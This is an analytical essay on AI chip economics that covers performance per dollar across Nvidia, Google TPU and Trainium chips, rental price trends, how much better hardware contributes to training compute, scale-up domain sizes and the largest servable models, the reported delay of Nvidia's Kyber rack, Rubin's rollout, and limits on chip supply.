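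TPP still favors a chip whose 4-bit arithmetic is unusually fast. The GB300 scores 40,000 in FP8, the same as the GB200, but 60,000 in FP4. The study appears to use the FP4 score. With the FP8 score, the GB300's performance per dollar falls from 2.33 to about 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76. A lab that worked only in FP8 would have got more arithmetic per dollar from the older GB200, though less memory.

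Correcting for this lowers the late-2025 average from 2.32 to about 1.9, which means performance per dollar roughly doubled in under three years rather than rising 2.5-fold. Narrow formats therefore explain some of the recent gain, but not most of it.

Epoch AI prices the H100 at $26,000 in 2025, and its figures imply about $37,000 for the GB200. For 44 percent more money, buyers got about 2.5 times the H100's FP8 speed. Most of that gain came from the GB200's second die. Prices alone aren't enough to tell whether Nvidia had become better at making such chips or had accepted a smaller markup.

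### What Google pays and what others pay

Nvidia's chips have improved too. The company's best score rose from 0.80 for the H100 in early 2023 to 2.33 for the GB300 in late 2025, a 2.9-fold gain. The average for the Nvidia chips that the study lists separately rose 2.8-fold, slightly more than the average for all chips. TPUs made up too little of the spending to have driven the overall trend. In late 2025, the v6e accounted for less than 3 percent of spending, and "other" chips, which include the remaining TPUs, for 15 percent.

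Google does have a large lead in level. The TPU v6e scores 5.88, or 2.5 times as much as the GB300. Amazon's Trainium2 is also well ahead and scores 4.38, almost twice as much as the GB300. Both companies are the main users of the chips they design.

This matters because the study prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, while for TPUs Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses an estimate of what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Observer puts Nvidia's gross margin at 74.8 percent. If Nvidia sold the GB300 for what it costs to make, the price would therefore fall by about three quarters and the score would rise from 2.33 to around 9, well above the v6e's. This result is approximate, because the margin covers all of Nvidia's products and comes from a later year, but it shows that the v6e's lead could come entirely from the difference in markups.

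Google can spend the saving on more chips, but an outside customer may get little of it. Epoch AI plans to include the prices that outside customers pay, which will probably lower the measured performance per dollar of TPUs even though the chips have not changed.

The study names the v6e as the chip with the highest performance per dollar, although it also covers Ironwood, the newer TPU. Ironwood therefore seems to give Google no more peak arithmetic per dollar than the v6e did. Google may have chosen to spend more on memory and on links between chips, which TPP doesn't measure. Still, judged only by peak arithmetic per dollar, Google's chips rather than Nvidia's would appear to have stalled.

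### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

Dettmers dates the peak of performance per dollar to around 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has about 200 times the TPP. If performance per dollar had peaked in 2018, nearly all of the 37-fold gain would have had to come between 2016 and 2018.

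Comparing the GB300 with the V100, Nvidia's flagship in 2018, also contradicts the date. The V100 had a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. The GB300 has 30 times that TPP and costs about $42,000 by the study's figures. In today's money, a V100 would have had to cost less than about $1,400 to match it per dollar, and the P100, Nvidia's flagship before the V100, had cost about $7,700.

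Even if the V100 cost no more than the P100, an assumption that favors Dettmers, the GB300 would give about 5.5 times as much TPP per dollar as the V100. In 16-bit arithmetic, which both chips support, it would give 3.6 times as much. Performance per dollar clearly did not peak in 2018, even without counting the gains from narrower number formats.

But 3.6 times over eight years is only about 17 percent a year, roughly a third of the growth rate in the recent study. The real figure is higher if the V100 cost more than the P100, as it probably did. Dettmers is wrong about the date, but he has a reasonable point that gains in a fixed format have been slower than the headline gains.

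The study ends before Rubin, so it cannot test his forecast for chips released after 2025, but Rubin's data sheet shows what price would prove him right. Rubin gives more FP8 arithmetic per dollar than a $37,000 GB200 if it costs less than about $130,000. To give more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, where its speed rose much less, it must cost less than about $60,000.

Prices for 2026 are harder to compare. A B300 "rack" sells for about $600,000 outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which cites the Financial Times. That is far too little for a rack of 72 chips, so "rack" probably means a server with eight. That would be $75,000 per chip, but the price includes processors, memory and network equipment that Epoch AI leaves out, so we can't tell from it whether the chips themselves have become more expensive.

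### Renting instead of buying

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour, and rents have moved very differently from purchase prices. One-year contracts for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At the October 2025 rates, renters got about 1.8 times as much computing per dollar from the same chip.

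SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a typical one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected Hopper rents to keep falling as Blackwell arrived. The article attributes the rise to coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open models. Supply also fell short, partly because more expensive memory pushed up server prices and some operators delayed or dropped their plans.

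Rents rose further during 2026, most for chips with more memory or a newer design. The investment firm a16z found that from January to October, rents rose 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The data come from Ornn, which brokers computing capacity. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that a16z's crypto arm led an investment round in Ornn, so the data may not be entirely neutral.

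If the B200 figure is right, a dollar of rent bought less than half as much computing on that chip in October 2026 as in January. So for some renters, performance per dollar fell sharply, because scarcity raised the rent on the same chip.

The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, so its rise apparently shows that customers will pay extra for memory alone. Peak speed doesn't measure that difference.

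The price list of Nebius, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, allows a comparison between chip generations from a single source. Nebius raised its hourly prices on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table divides the new prices by peak speed. It uses the GB200's speed for the B200 and the GB300's for the B300, which may make both look slightly better than they are.

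| Chip | Price per hour | Per petaFLOP/s of FP8 | Per petaFLOP/s of FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.50 | $2.27 | – |
| H200 | $5.40 | $2.73 | – |
| B200 | $8.50 | $1.70 | $0.85 |
| B300 | $9.50 | $1.90 | $0.63 |

In FP8, renting a B200 gives about a third more peak arithmetic per dollar than renting an H100, while buying the chips gives 76 percent more. Nebius therefore keeps part of the newer chip's advantage, which it can do because customers have few alternatives. A B200 rented out at the list price every hour of the year would bring in about $74,000, twice the $37,000 purchase price of a GB200 implied by Epoch AI's figures. Nebius also has to pay for the rest of the server, the building, electricity and staff, and it will not rent out every chip all the time. Still, the gap suggests that companies that bought their chips early got much more for their money than those now renting.

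Rental prices are also indirect evidence of quality, since Nebius can charge 1.9 times as much for a B200 as for an H100. Market data suggest a larger gap. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 in October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 in late November, about 3.5 times as much. The two figures come from different weeks and possibly from different kinds of data, so the ratio is rough.

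Customers seem to value the upgrade from the B200 to the B300 much less. The B300, which has more memory but is faster only in FP4, cost just 14 percent more in late November.

All these rents are uncertain, because sources disagree even about the same chip. In the week when H100 transactions averaged $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53. Averages over groups of chips can also mislead when the mix of chips changes. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the median posted price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but the selection of chips on offer also changed. The median for 2020–2023 chips rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for the oldest group it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The oldest chips lost value even during a shortage, which suggests that newer ones are better.

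Sellers' statements are the weakest evidence. Ko reports in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다* that the chief executive of Crusoe, a data center company that Nvidia backs, says A100s and H100s now rent for more than when they were new. SemiAnalysis's contract prices don't support this for the H100, at least up to April 2026, when a one-year contract cost $2.10 to $2.70, still below the range for early 2023.

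### How much better chips add to training compute

The computing that goes into a training run depends on how much a laboratory spends on it and how much computing each dollar buys:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. It estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives about 5.2-fold a year, close to the estimated 5 and within Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6.

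By these figures, if chips stopped improving per dollar and laboratories kept raising their spending as quickly as before, training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year, doubling every 6.6 months instead of every 5.2. After three years, the largest training runs would use about 43 times as much computing as today instead of 125 times. They would reach the 125-fold level about ten months late.

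Laboratories could also try to compensate by spending more. On the present trend, the successor to a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $4.3 billion in three years. Without better chips, that successor would cost about $12.5 billion. A stall would therefore make growth in training compute much harder to pay for, though it would not stop that growth at once.

### How firm the estimate is

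The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the three trends cover different periods. From early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year, so almost all the growth in training compute in those months must have come from other sources. Laboratories also train on chips that they or their suppliers bought earlier, so a better chip affects training runs only after a delay.

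The growth in cost is uncertain too. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data to July 2026, finds that the most expensive run costs about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, or only about a doubling each year. The next table combines each estimate with the 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar. Since the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

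| Source for the growth in cost | Cost per year | Implied compute per year | Share of growth from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3.5× | 5.2× | 24% |
| Fattorini and colleagues | 2.4× | 3.6× | 31% |
| Poleg | about 2× | about 3× | about 37% |

Better chips thus account for between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The share from better chips is larger when spending grows more slowly, so if investors became more cautious, a stall in hardware would remove a larger share of the growth than it would today.

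The figure of 1.49 also covers only the purchase price of the chip, and a training run has other costs. Fattorini and colleagues attribute 15 to 22 percent of the cost to other server components, 9 to 13 percent to the links between servers and 2 to 6 percent to energy, and for some models staff cost tens of millions of dollars. If chips made up half of the total and the other half got no cheaper per unit of computing, a 49 percent improvement in chips would give a laboratory only about 20 percent more computing for its money. This assumption is pessimistic, because faster chips also need fewer servers and links for the same work.

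Data on whole systems suggest a figure in between. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful system in March 2025, cost $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. If past trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, so cost and power would both grow about 1.9-fold a year. Computing per watt has grown 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Since cost and power grow at about the same rate, computing per dollar must have grown about as fast as computing per watt. With 1.34 in place of 1.49, training compute grows 4.7-fold a year, still within Epoch AI's range.

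Energy is a small part of the total cost, so more efficient chips save little money directly. They matter more to a laboratory that cannot get enough electricity. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year because its hardware also became more efficient. Without that improvement, OpenAI's computing power would only have tripled each year, however much money it had.

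### Longer training runs

The growth in training compute can also be divided without using prices. For models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6-fold yearly growth, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold the same analysis measures directly, because the data for some models are incomplete. Faster chips account for about 27 percent of the combined growth, close to the estimate from prices.

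However, the two estimates measure different things. A chip that becomes cheaper but no faster improves performance per dollar and leaves speed per chip unchanged. Laboratories would then buy more chips, and the gain would show up in the number of chips. A chip with twice the silicon at twice the price improves speed per chip but leaves performance per dollar unchanged.

Training time cannot grow for much longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a laboratory would do better to start later and use the improved methods and chips available by then. If the trend continues, training runs will reach that length around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029.

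If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. A complete stall in chip performance per dollar would have almost the same effect. Someone who saw training compute slow down in 2027 or 2028 might easily blame the chips when the cause was that runs had stopped getting longer. Laboratories could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would have to buy or rent them.

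### Better chips matter more for the total supply

The largest training runs are unusual because their budgets have grown so quickly. For the world's AI chip purchases as a whole, better hardware has recently mattered more. The following figures are sums of the quarterly data in Epoch AI's study, in constant dollars.

| Growth in | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
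| Performance per dollar | 1.2× | 1.9× |
| Total computing sold | 3.8× | 3.1× |

In 2024, buyers got more computing mainly because they spent three times as much. In 2025, more than half of the growth came from better performance per dollar. Performance per dollar still contributed slightly more than spending if we count only 8-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the GB300's strength in FP4. By that measure, the total grew about 2.7-fold.

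If Blackwell had not existed and buyers had spent the same money that year on chips no better than those of 2024, they would have received 1.6 times as much computing as the year before, instead of about three times as much. Laboratories would have competed for a much smaller supply, and the rent they paid for computing would probably have started to rise sooner.

Rising rents also make spending a less reliable guide to how much computing a company gets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Part of any such increase may pay for higher prices instead of more chips. SemiAnalysis reports that large laboratories often sign contracts for four or five years, which gives them some protection. A smaller company that has to renew its contract every year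 could double its spending on B200s in 2026 and get no more computing.

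## Google's advantage in linking chips, and how soon new chips enter use

Peak speed and purchase price give little reason to treat Google's TPUs as an exception. The best reason is the number of chips Google can link into a single scale-up domain, where they work almost as one. Nvidia's largest domain has 72 GPUs, while a full pod of Google's TPU 8t has 9,600 chips. Vahdat puts the pod's shared memory at two petabytes, about 100 times that of a Rubin rack.

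### Why a very large model needs a large domain

The largest models consist of many experts, and each token uses the weights of only a few. But a busy service generates tokens for hundreds of users at once, and together those tokens use nearly every expert. The chips therefore read nearly all the weights on each pass.

Chips in one domain can share this work. Each holds part of every layer and reads it at the same time as the others, so 72 chips can read their combined memory in the time one chip takes to read its own. They must exchange results at every layer, which is quick only over very fast links.

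Suppose an operator splits its HBM evenly between a model's weights (its parameters) and users' key-value caches. If each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte, one terabyte of HBM has room for a trillion parameters.

| Scale-up domain | Chips | HBM | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 0.64 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 13 TB | 13 trillion |
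| Nvidia GB300 or Rubin rack | 72 | 21 TB | 21 trillion |
| Google Ironwood, smallest pod | 256 | 49 TB | 49 trillion |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,152 | 332 TB | 332 trillion |
| Google Ironwood, full pod | 9,216 | 1,770 TB | 1,770 trillion |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 2,070 TB | 2,070 trillion |

Ironwood can also store weights in 4 bits, although it can't multiply in that format. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead halves the number of parameters that fit on any of these systems.

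A model too big for one domain can run on several in a pipeline, with the first layers in one rack, the next layers in another and so on. Each rack passes its results on only once per token, so ordinary network links are good enough. Every added rack makes room for a bigger model but slows down the answers, because each token has to go through the racks in turn.

### Nesov's upper limits

Vladimir Nesov uses this tradeoff to estimate the largest model that each generation of hardware can serve at a reasonable speed. He requires at least 80 tokens per second for each user, counting only the time to read memory, and expects perhaps 60 in practice. He also assumes that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, so one pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds.

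Let T be the time a chip needs to read its whole memory. In a pipeline of N racks, reading the weights takes half of T in each rack. Reading the caches adds only another half of T in total, however long the pipeline is, because at any moment each rack is working for only one Nth of the users. Therefore:

time per pass = (N + 1) × T ÷ 2

For the GB200, T is about 24 milliseconds. A pass takes 24 milliseconds with one rack, 36 with two and 48 with three. Nesov's target therefore allows at most two racks, which can hold about 27 trillion parameters.

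| System | Time to read all memory | Longest pipeline | Nesov's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 20 ms | 2 servers | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 30 ms | 1 server | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 24 ms | 2 racks | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 36 ms | 1 rack | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 13 ms | 4 racks | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra in the planned Kyber rack | 12–13 ms | 4 racks | 442 trillion |

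These are one forecaster's estimates, and his method produces some odd results. For example, it gives the GB300 a lower limit than the GB200, even though the GB300 has more memory and the same bandwidth. An operator could match the GB200 by leaving the GB300's extra memory empty.

The speed target matters even more. With a target of 40 tokens per second, a pipeline of five GB200 racks would be fast enough, and the limit would rise from 27 trillion parameters to about 67 trillion.

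The estimate for Rubin also assumes a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, which Nvidia later lowered to 19.2. At the lower bandwidth, reading the whole memory takes 15 milliseconds, and a pass through four racks takes exactly 37.5. The limit of 83 trillion still holds, but it leaves no time for the network or the arithmetic, both of which Nesov leaves out.

### Is Nvidia behind?

In late 2025, Nesov argued that Nvidia was about a year behind in serving models with trillions of parameters. For models with tens of trillions, he expected it to catch up only in 2028 or 2029. Most of the Nvidia systems then in use were eight-chip servers with 0.6 to 1.4 TB of memory. Linked groups of Google's v6e chips had 8 TB and Amazon's Trainium2 Ultra systems had 6 TB, so Google and Anthropic could serve larger models at a reasonable cost. Nesov predicted that OpenAI would have to keep the fairly small GPT-5 as its main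 model until it had enough NVL72 racks, in mid to late 2026.

Even in this account, Amazon's systems were in the same class as Google's, so Google was not the only exception. Nvidia was probably at a disadvantage, though. Nesov calculates that a model making the best use of the training compute available in 2024 would have had about 4.2 trillion parameters, roughly three times what he thinks Nvidia's servers could handle at the target speed.

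His estimates from mid-2026 no longer show such a gap. He now puts the largest models of 2026 at about 10 trillion parameters, which fit in a single GB200 rack at 4 bits each. For 2027 he expects about 30 trillion, far below the 83 trillion he thinks Rubin racks can serve. A laboratory with a full Ironwood pod could fit a model many times larger than it had the computing power to train.

These model sizes are even less certain than the limits. The largest developers generally keep the figures secret, so Nesov infers them from training compute, assuming that 200 trillion tokens of data are usable and that each token uses about one eighth of a model's parameters. In late 2025 he thought models with tens of trillions of parameters might appear around the end of 2026, so his estimate has since come down.

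He expects a much bigger jump in 2028, to 240 trillion parameters, because he assumes labs will build models in which each token uses only one thirtieth of the parameters. Four Kyber racks could serve such a model at his target speed, but four Rubin racks could not. Google's advantage could therefore return in 2028 if Kyber, Nvidia's next rack, is late and labs want models of that size.

### Objections to the argument

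DeepSeek already spreads a model's experts across many servers. Its smallest unit for generating tokens with DeepSeek-V3 had 320 GPUs in 40 servers. If each GPU had 80 GB of memory, the unit had 25.6 TB, more than a Rubin rack. DeepSeek did not need that much memory, since the model's 671 billion weights would have fit in two servers at 8 bits. It evidently found it efficient to use slower links between servers for work that Nesov reserves for a single domain.

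Nesov replies that the largest models probably can't do this. Each layer needs two exchanges over the network, one to send tokens to their experts and one to collect the results, so any delay adds up. At 50 microseconds per exchange, a model with 100 layers would lose 10 of its 37.5 milliseconds. At 150 microseconds, it would lose 30, leaving almost no time to read the weights. Whether the method works therefore depends on network delay, and Nesov accepts that it might.

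Measurements support his view that fast links matter, most clearly Signal65's comparison of a GB200 rack, which links 72 chips, with AMD's MI355X, which links 8. But going from 72 linked chips to thousands should help much less for models that already fit in one or two racks.

Another objection is that models may have fewer parameters than Nesov forecasts. One commenter cited Farseer, a newer scaling law that implies larger training runs should use more data per parameter than he assumes. Models would then have fewer parameters for the same training compute, and large domains would matter less. Nesov says he takes his ratio of data to parameters from experiments and does not rely on either scaling law. Both sides are extrapolating a long way, since the experiments behind Farseer used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that Nesov attributes to the largest models of 2026.

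A pod of thousands of TPUs is also not equivalent to one huge Nvidia rack, because a message between two distant TPUs may have to pass through several others on the way. Google designed a new layout for the TPU 8i, its inference chip, to shorten these routes. Four chips form a fully connected board, eight boards form a group and 36 groups form a pod of 1,152 chips. According to Vahdat, this layout cuts the longest route by more than half. The pod is much smaller than the 9,600-chip pod Google uses for training, which suggests that its engineers don't think the largest possible pod is best for fast answers.

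### The reported delay of Kyber

Nvidia's planned answer to Google's pods is Kyber, a rack that links 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs. Nesov expects it to have about 110 TB of memory, more than five times as much as today's Rubin rack. Nvidia had scheduled it for 2027.

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. According to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, the cause is the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack that is hard to manufacture. Huang had shown Kyber on stage three months earlier.

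SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had dropped its fallback of joining two current racks back to back, because cloud companies objected to the awkward layout and the work of running it. A still larger system, with eight racks connected by optical links, would probably come late or in small numbers. James (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that this would leave Nvidia without a proven way to link more Rubin Ultra chips than its current rack, Oberon, can hold.

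Nvidia has not clearly denied the rumored Kyber delay. According to the headline of Tu (2026), *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, Nvidia denied the rumor. But a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact", which *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* notes neither confirms nor denies a delay. Huang did call reports of delays untrue, but he was talking about the current Rubin generation.

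In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the roadmap was "on track" (Nvidia's results announcement), but again gave no date for Kyber. Tu's sources in the Taiwanese supply chain thought that a delay to Kyber would hardly affect Nvidia's chip roadmap or its dominance.

All the detailed reports go back to SemiAnalysis, so the delay is plausible but unconfirmed. The design of the Rubin Ultra chip is uncertain too. In July, Tom's Hardware mentioned a report that Nvidia had replaced the planned version, which had four compute dies, with one that has two dies and half the performance. In November, the same outlet's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) still described Rubin Ultra as a four-die chip. Nvidia presented a system named "Kyber Galaxy" in December, but this is a 72-GPU Rubin rack redesigned for use in orbit.

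If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia's largest domain will stay at 72 GPUs until sometime in 2028. Tom's Hardware expects AMD to link up to 256 of its MI500 chips by then, so Google would not be alone in offering larger domains. Nvidia's delay would loosely fit Dettmers's prediction that gains from better racks would run out in 2026 or 2027. But the delay would come from a circuit board that is hard to make, an engineering problem that Nvidia may have solved by 2028.

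The delay would matter little for a model with 30 trillion parameters but a great deal for one with 240 trillion. Nesov expects Rubin Ultra's memory dies to hold a third more than Rubin's, so with the same number of dies per package, four racks of 72 chips could serve about 110 trillion parameters. Nvidia's customers would then have to accept slower answers, spread the experts across racks or build smaller models. This is the most plausible way for TPUs to become a real exception, and it depends on forecasts for both the rack and the models.

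### From announcement to trained models

A new chip affects frontier models only after laboratories have enough of them, and that takes much longer than product launches suggest.

| Stage | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's launch presentation | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| First large sales | Late 2024 | August to October 2026 |
| Majority of new spending | Spring 2025 | Not by October 2026 |
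| Enough racks to serve the largest models widely (Nesov) | 2025 to 2026 | 2027 |
| Use in the largest pretraining runs (Nesov) | Models of 2027 | Models of 2029 |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nesov thinks laboratories pretrained the largest models of 2026 on about 200,000 H100s, which date from 2022, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. He expects Blackwell to take over this work for models released in 2027 and 2028, and Rubin only in 2029.

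By these estimates, a chip is first used in the largest training runs about three years after its launch. Laboratories can use new chips much sooner for smaller runs, for reinforcement learning and for serving users, and early deliveries may be just large enough for that. But if chips had stopped improving in 2026, the effect might not appear in the largest pretraining runs until about 2029. The capabilities of this year's models are therefore poor evidence about Rubin, as Fu argued when he called models a lagging indicator.

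The long gap exists even when nothing goes wrong. Nesov explains that factories and construction crews turn out chips, racks and buildings gradually, over months or even two years, so the first systems start running long before most of the others. He also notes that Nvidia has to announce products earlier than Google does because its outside customers need time to plan. Counting from the announcement therefore makes Nvidia look slower than it is.

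Google also has delays. Vahdat promised in April 2026 that the eighth-generation TPUs would be generally available later that year, but outside customers were still waiting for them in mid-November.

### How fast Rubin is arriving

Rubin has roughly kept to its schedule. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia would deliver it in about the third quarter of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch*). In January 2026, all six chips of the new system were back from the manufacturers (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong*, 2026). Nvidia described Rubin as "in full production" when it published its results for the quarter that ended in July.

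Rubin's first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, a little under a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell had a similar share of all spending on AI chips in late 2024 and reached 60 percent two quarters later. If Rubin follows the same path, it will account for most of Nvidia's sales by spring 2027.

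Nvidia says that the largest cloud companies got Rubin systems working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Other customers may wait longer. In October, Nvidia said that installing such systems at a prepared site usually takes six months, and claimed that complete units built in a factory could cut this to as little as 14 days. The one-month figure probably excludes some of the installation work counted in the six months. Deliveries of the factory-built units should begin in early 2027, so nobody can check the 14-day claim yet.

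In December, Nvidia's Ian Buck said the company was producing more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. That is at least 72,000 GPUs a month. Measured by peak FP8 speed, three months of production at this rate equal about 1.9 million H100s, nearly as much as all the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia was also still selling Blackwell. If each Rubin rack uses 225 kilowatts, as Nesov estimates, Nvidia would need a little over four months to produce enough racks to use one gigawatt.

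Production is only part of the delay, since the racks also need buildings and electricity. But Nvidia's Rubin chips reached customers in large numbers before Google offered them its eighth-generation TPUs, so these figures don't fit the claim that TPUs keep improving while Nvidia's customers wait for something better.

### Which laboratories use which chips

Google comes closest to relying only on its own chips. Vahdat writes that TPUs have run its Gemini models for years, and that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, helped design the latest generation. But Observer reports that Google Cloud already has Nvidia's Rubin racks running for its customers.

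Anthropic uses chips from several designers. Nesov thinks Anthropic served Opus 4.5, its leading model in late 2025, on Google's v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, and he expects it to receive about a gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 along with more Trainium. Anthropic's models have also run on Nvidia's GB300 in Microsoft's cloud since June 2026, according to Nvidia. A laboratory can therefore serve the same family of models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, although it must adapt its software to each.

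OpenAI depends much more heavily on Nvidia. Nesov estimates that its site in Abilene, Texas, has about 800,000 Blackwell compute dies, or 400,000 packaged chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia is providing up to $105 billion in credit support for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years, though Shan and colleagues also list OpenAI as a customer for Google's TPUs. Elon Musk's xAI also relies on Nvidia, and Buck named a newer laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, as a user of Rubin.

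Growth in a laboratory's spending is not evidence that the money goes to Nvidia. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia listed Anthropic first among the developers whose growing demand for computing supports its business, followed by Mistral, OpenAI and others. But by Nesov's account, Anthropic was then serving its best model mainly on other companies' chips.

Leading models have come both from OpenAI, which relies on Nvidia, and from Anthropic, which mostly uses other chips. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to pretrain, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have taken as many. If so, the two laboratories reached the same scale in the same year. He calculates that either 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips would do this work, using about 300 megawatts in both cases. This comparison leaves out Google's own models, and training compute is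 only one of the things that make a model good, but it doesn't suggest that Nvidia's customers had fallen behind.

### What happens when Google sells TPUs to others

From the start, Nesov expected OpenAI to fall behind only if it could not get gigawatts of TPUs or some other alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google has since made such a shortage less likely by selling TPU systems. Alphabet, its parent company, reported that these sales contributed to Google Cloud's 103 percent revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer. Google Cloud sells many other things, so the growth rate doesn't show how many TPUs outsiders bought.

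Switching to TPUs has also become easier. Vahdat says the eighth generation supports PyTorch, the usual software for building models, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running them. A lab that has spent years tuning its code for Nvidia's chips would still have to rewrite much of it and wait for delivery, and Google has to divide its supply between its own lab and competing ones.

Because Google sells TPUs, its possible technical advantage becomes a commercial one. If a model with 240 trillion parameters is worth building in 2028 and Kyber is late, any lab with a large enough TPU contract could serve it. Google would still get its chips at cost, while other labs would pay whatever markup Google set.

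## Limits on the supply of chips, memory and electricity

A contract for TPUs or GPUs helps a laboratory only if the factories can fill it, and since 2023 they have struggled to keep up with orders. This shortage is different from a stall in chip design, though the two are easily confused. A laboratory short of chips would benefit from another 100,000 of last year's model. If chip design had stalled, the laboratory would have nothing better to buy even if the factories had plenty of spare capacity.

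### Slower growth from a larger base

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT.

The growth rate has more than halved, but sales still rise by a larger amount each year. If chipmakers sell 1 unit of computing power in a quarter, a year of sixfold growth raises quarterly sales to 6 units, an increase of 5. A year of 2.5-fold growth then raises them to 15, an increase of 9, and a second year at that rate raises them to 37.5. In a stall, quarterly sales would stay at 6. With steady 2.5-fold annual growth, chips sold in the latest twelve months make up 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold.

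This total reflects both the number of chips and their speed, so it could grow just as fast without better chips if chipmakers made enough of an old design. The number they can make depends on a chain of suppliers, and a shortage at any one of them limits production.

### Wafers

The supply chain starts at TSMC, which prints compute dies onto silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. A chip therefore takes about four months to make in an existing factory, but shortages last much longer because new factories take years to build.

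Wafers were not the main limit on the supply of AI chips in 2025. Factories worldwide produced about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for that year's chips using the most advanced processes (3 to 5 nanometers). Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 percent of them, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and network equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls wafers a softer constraint because AI companies could get more by outbidding other customers.

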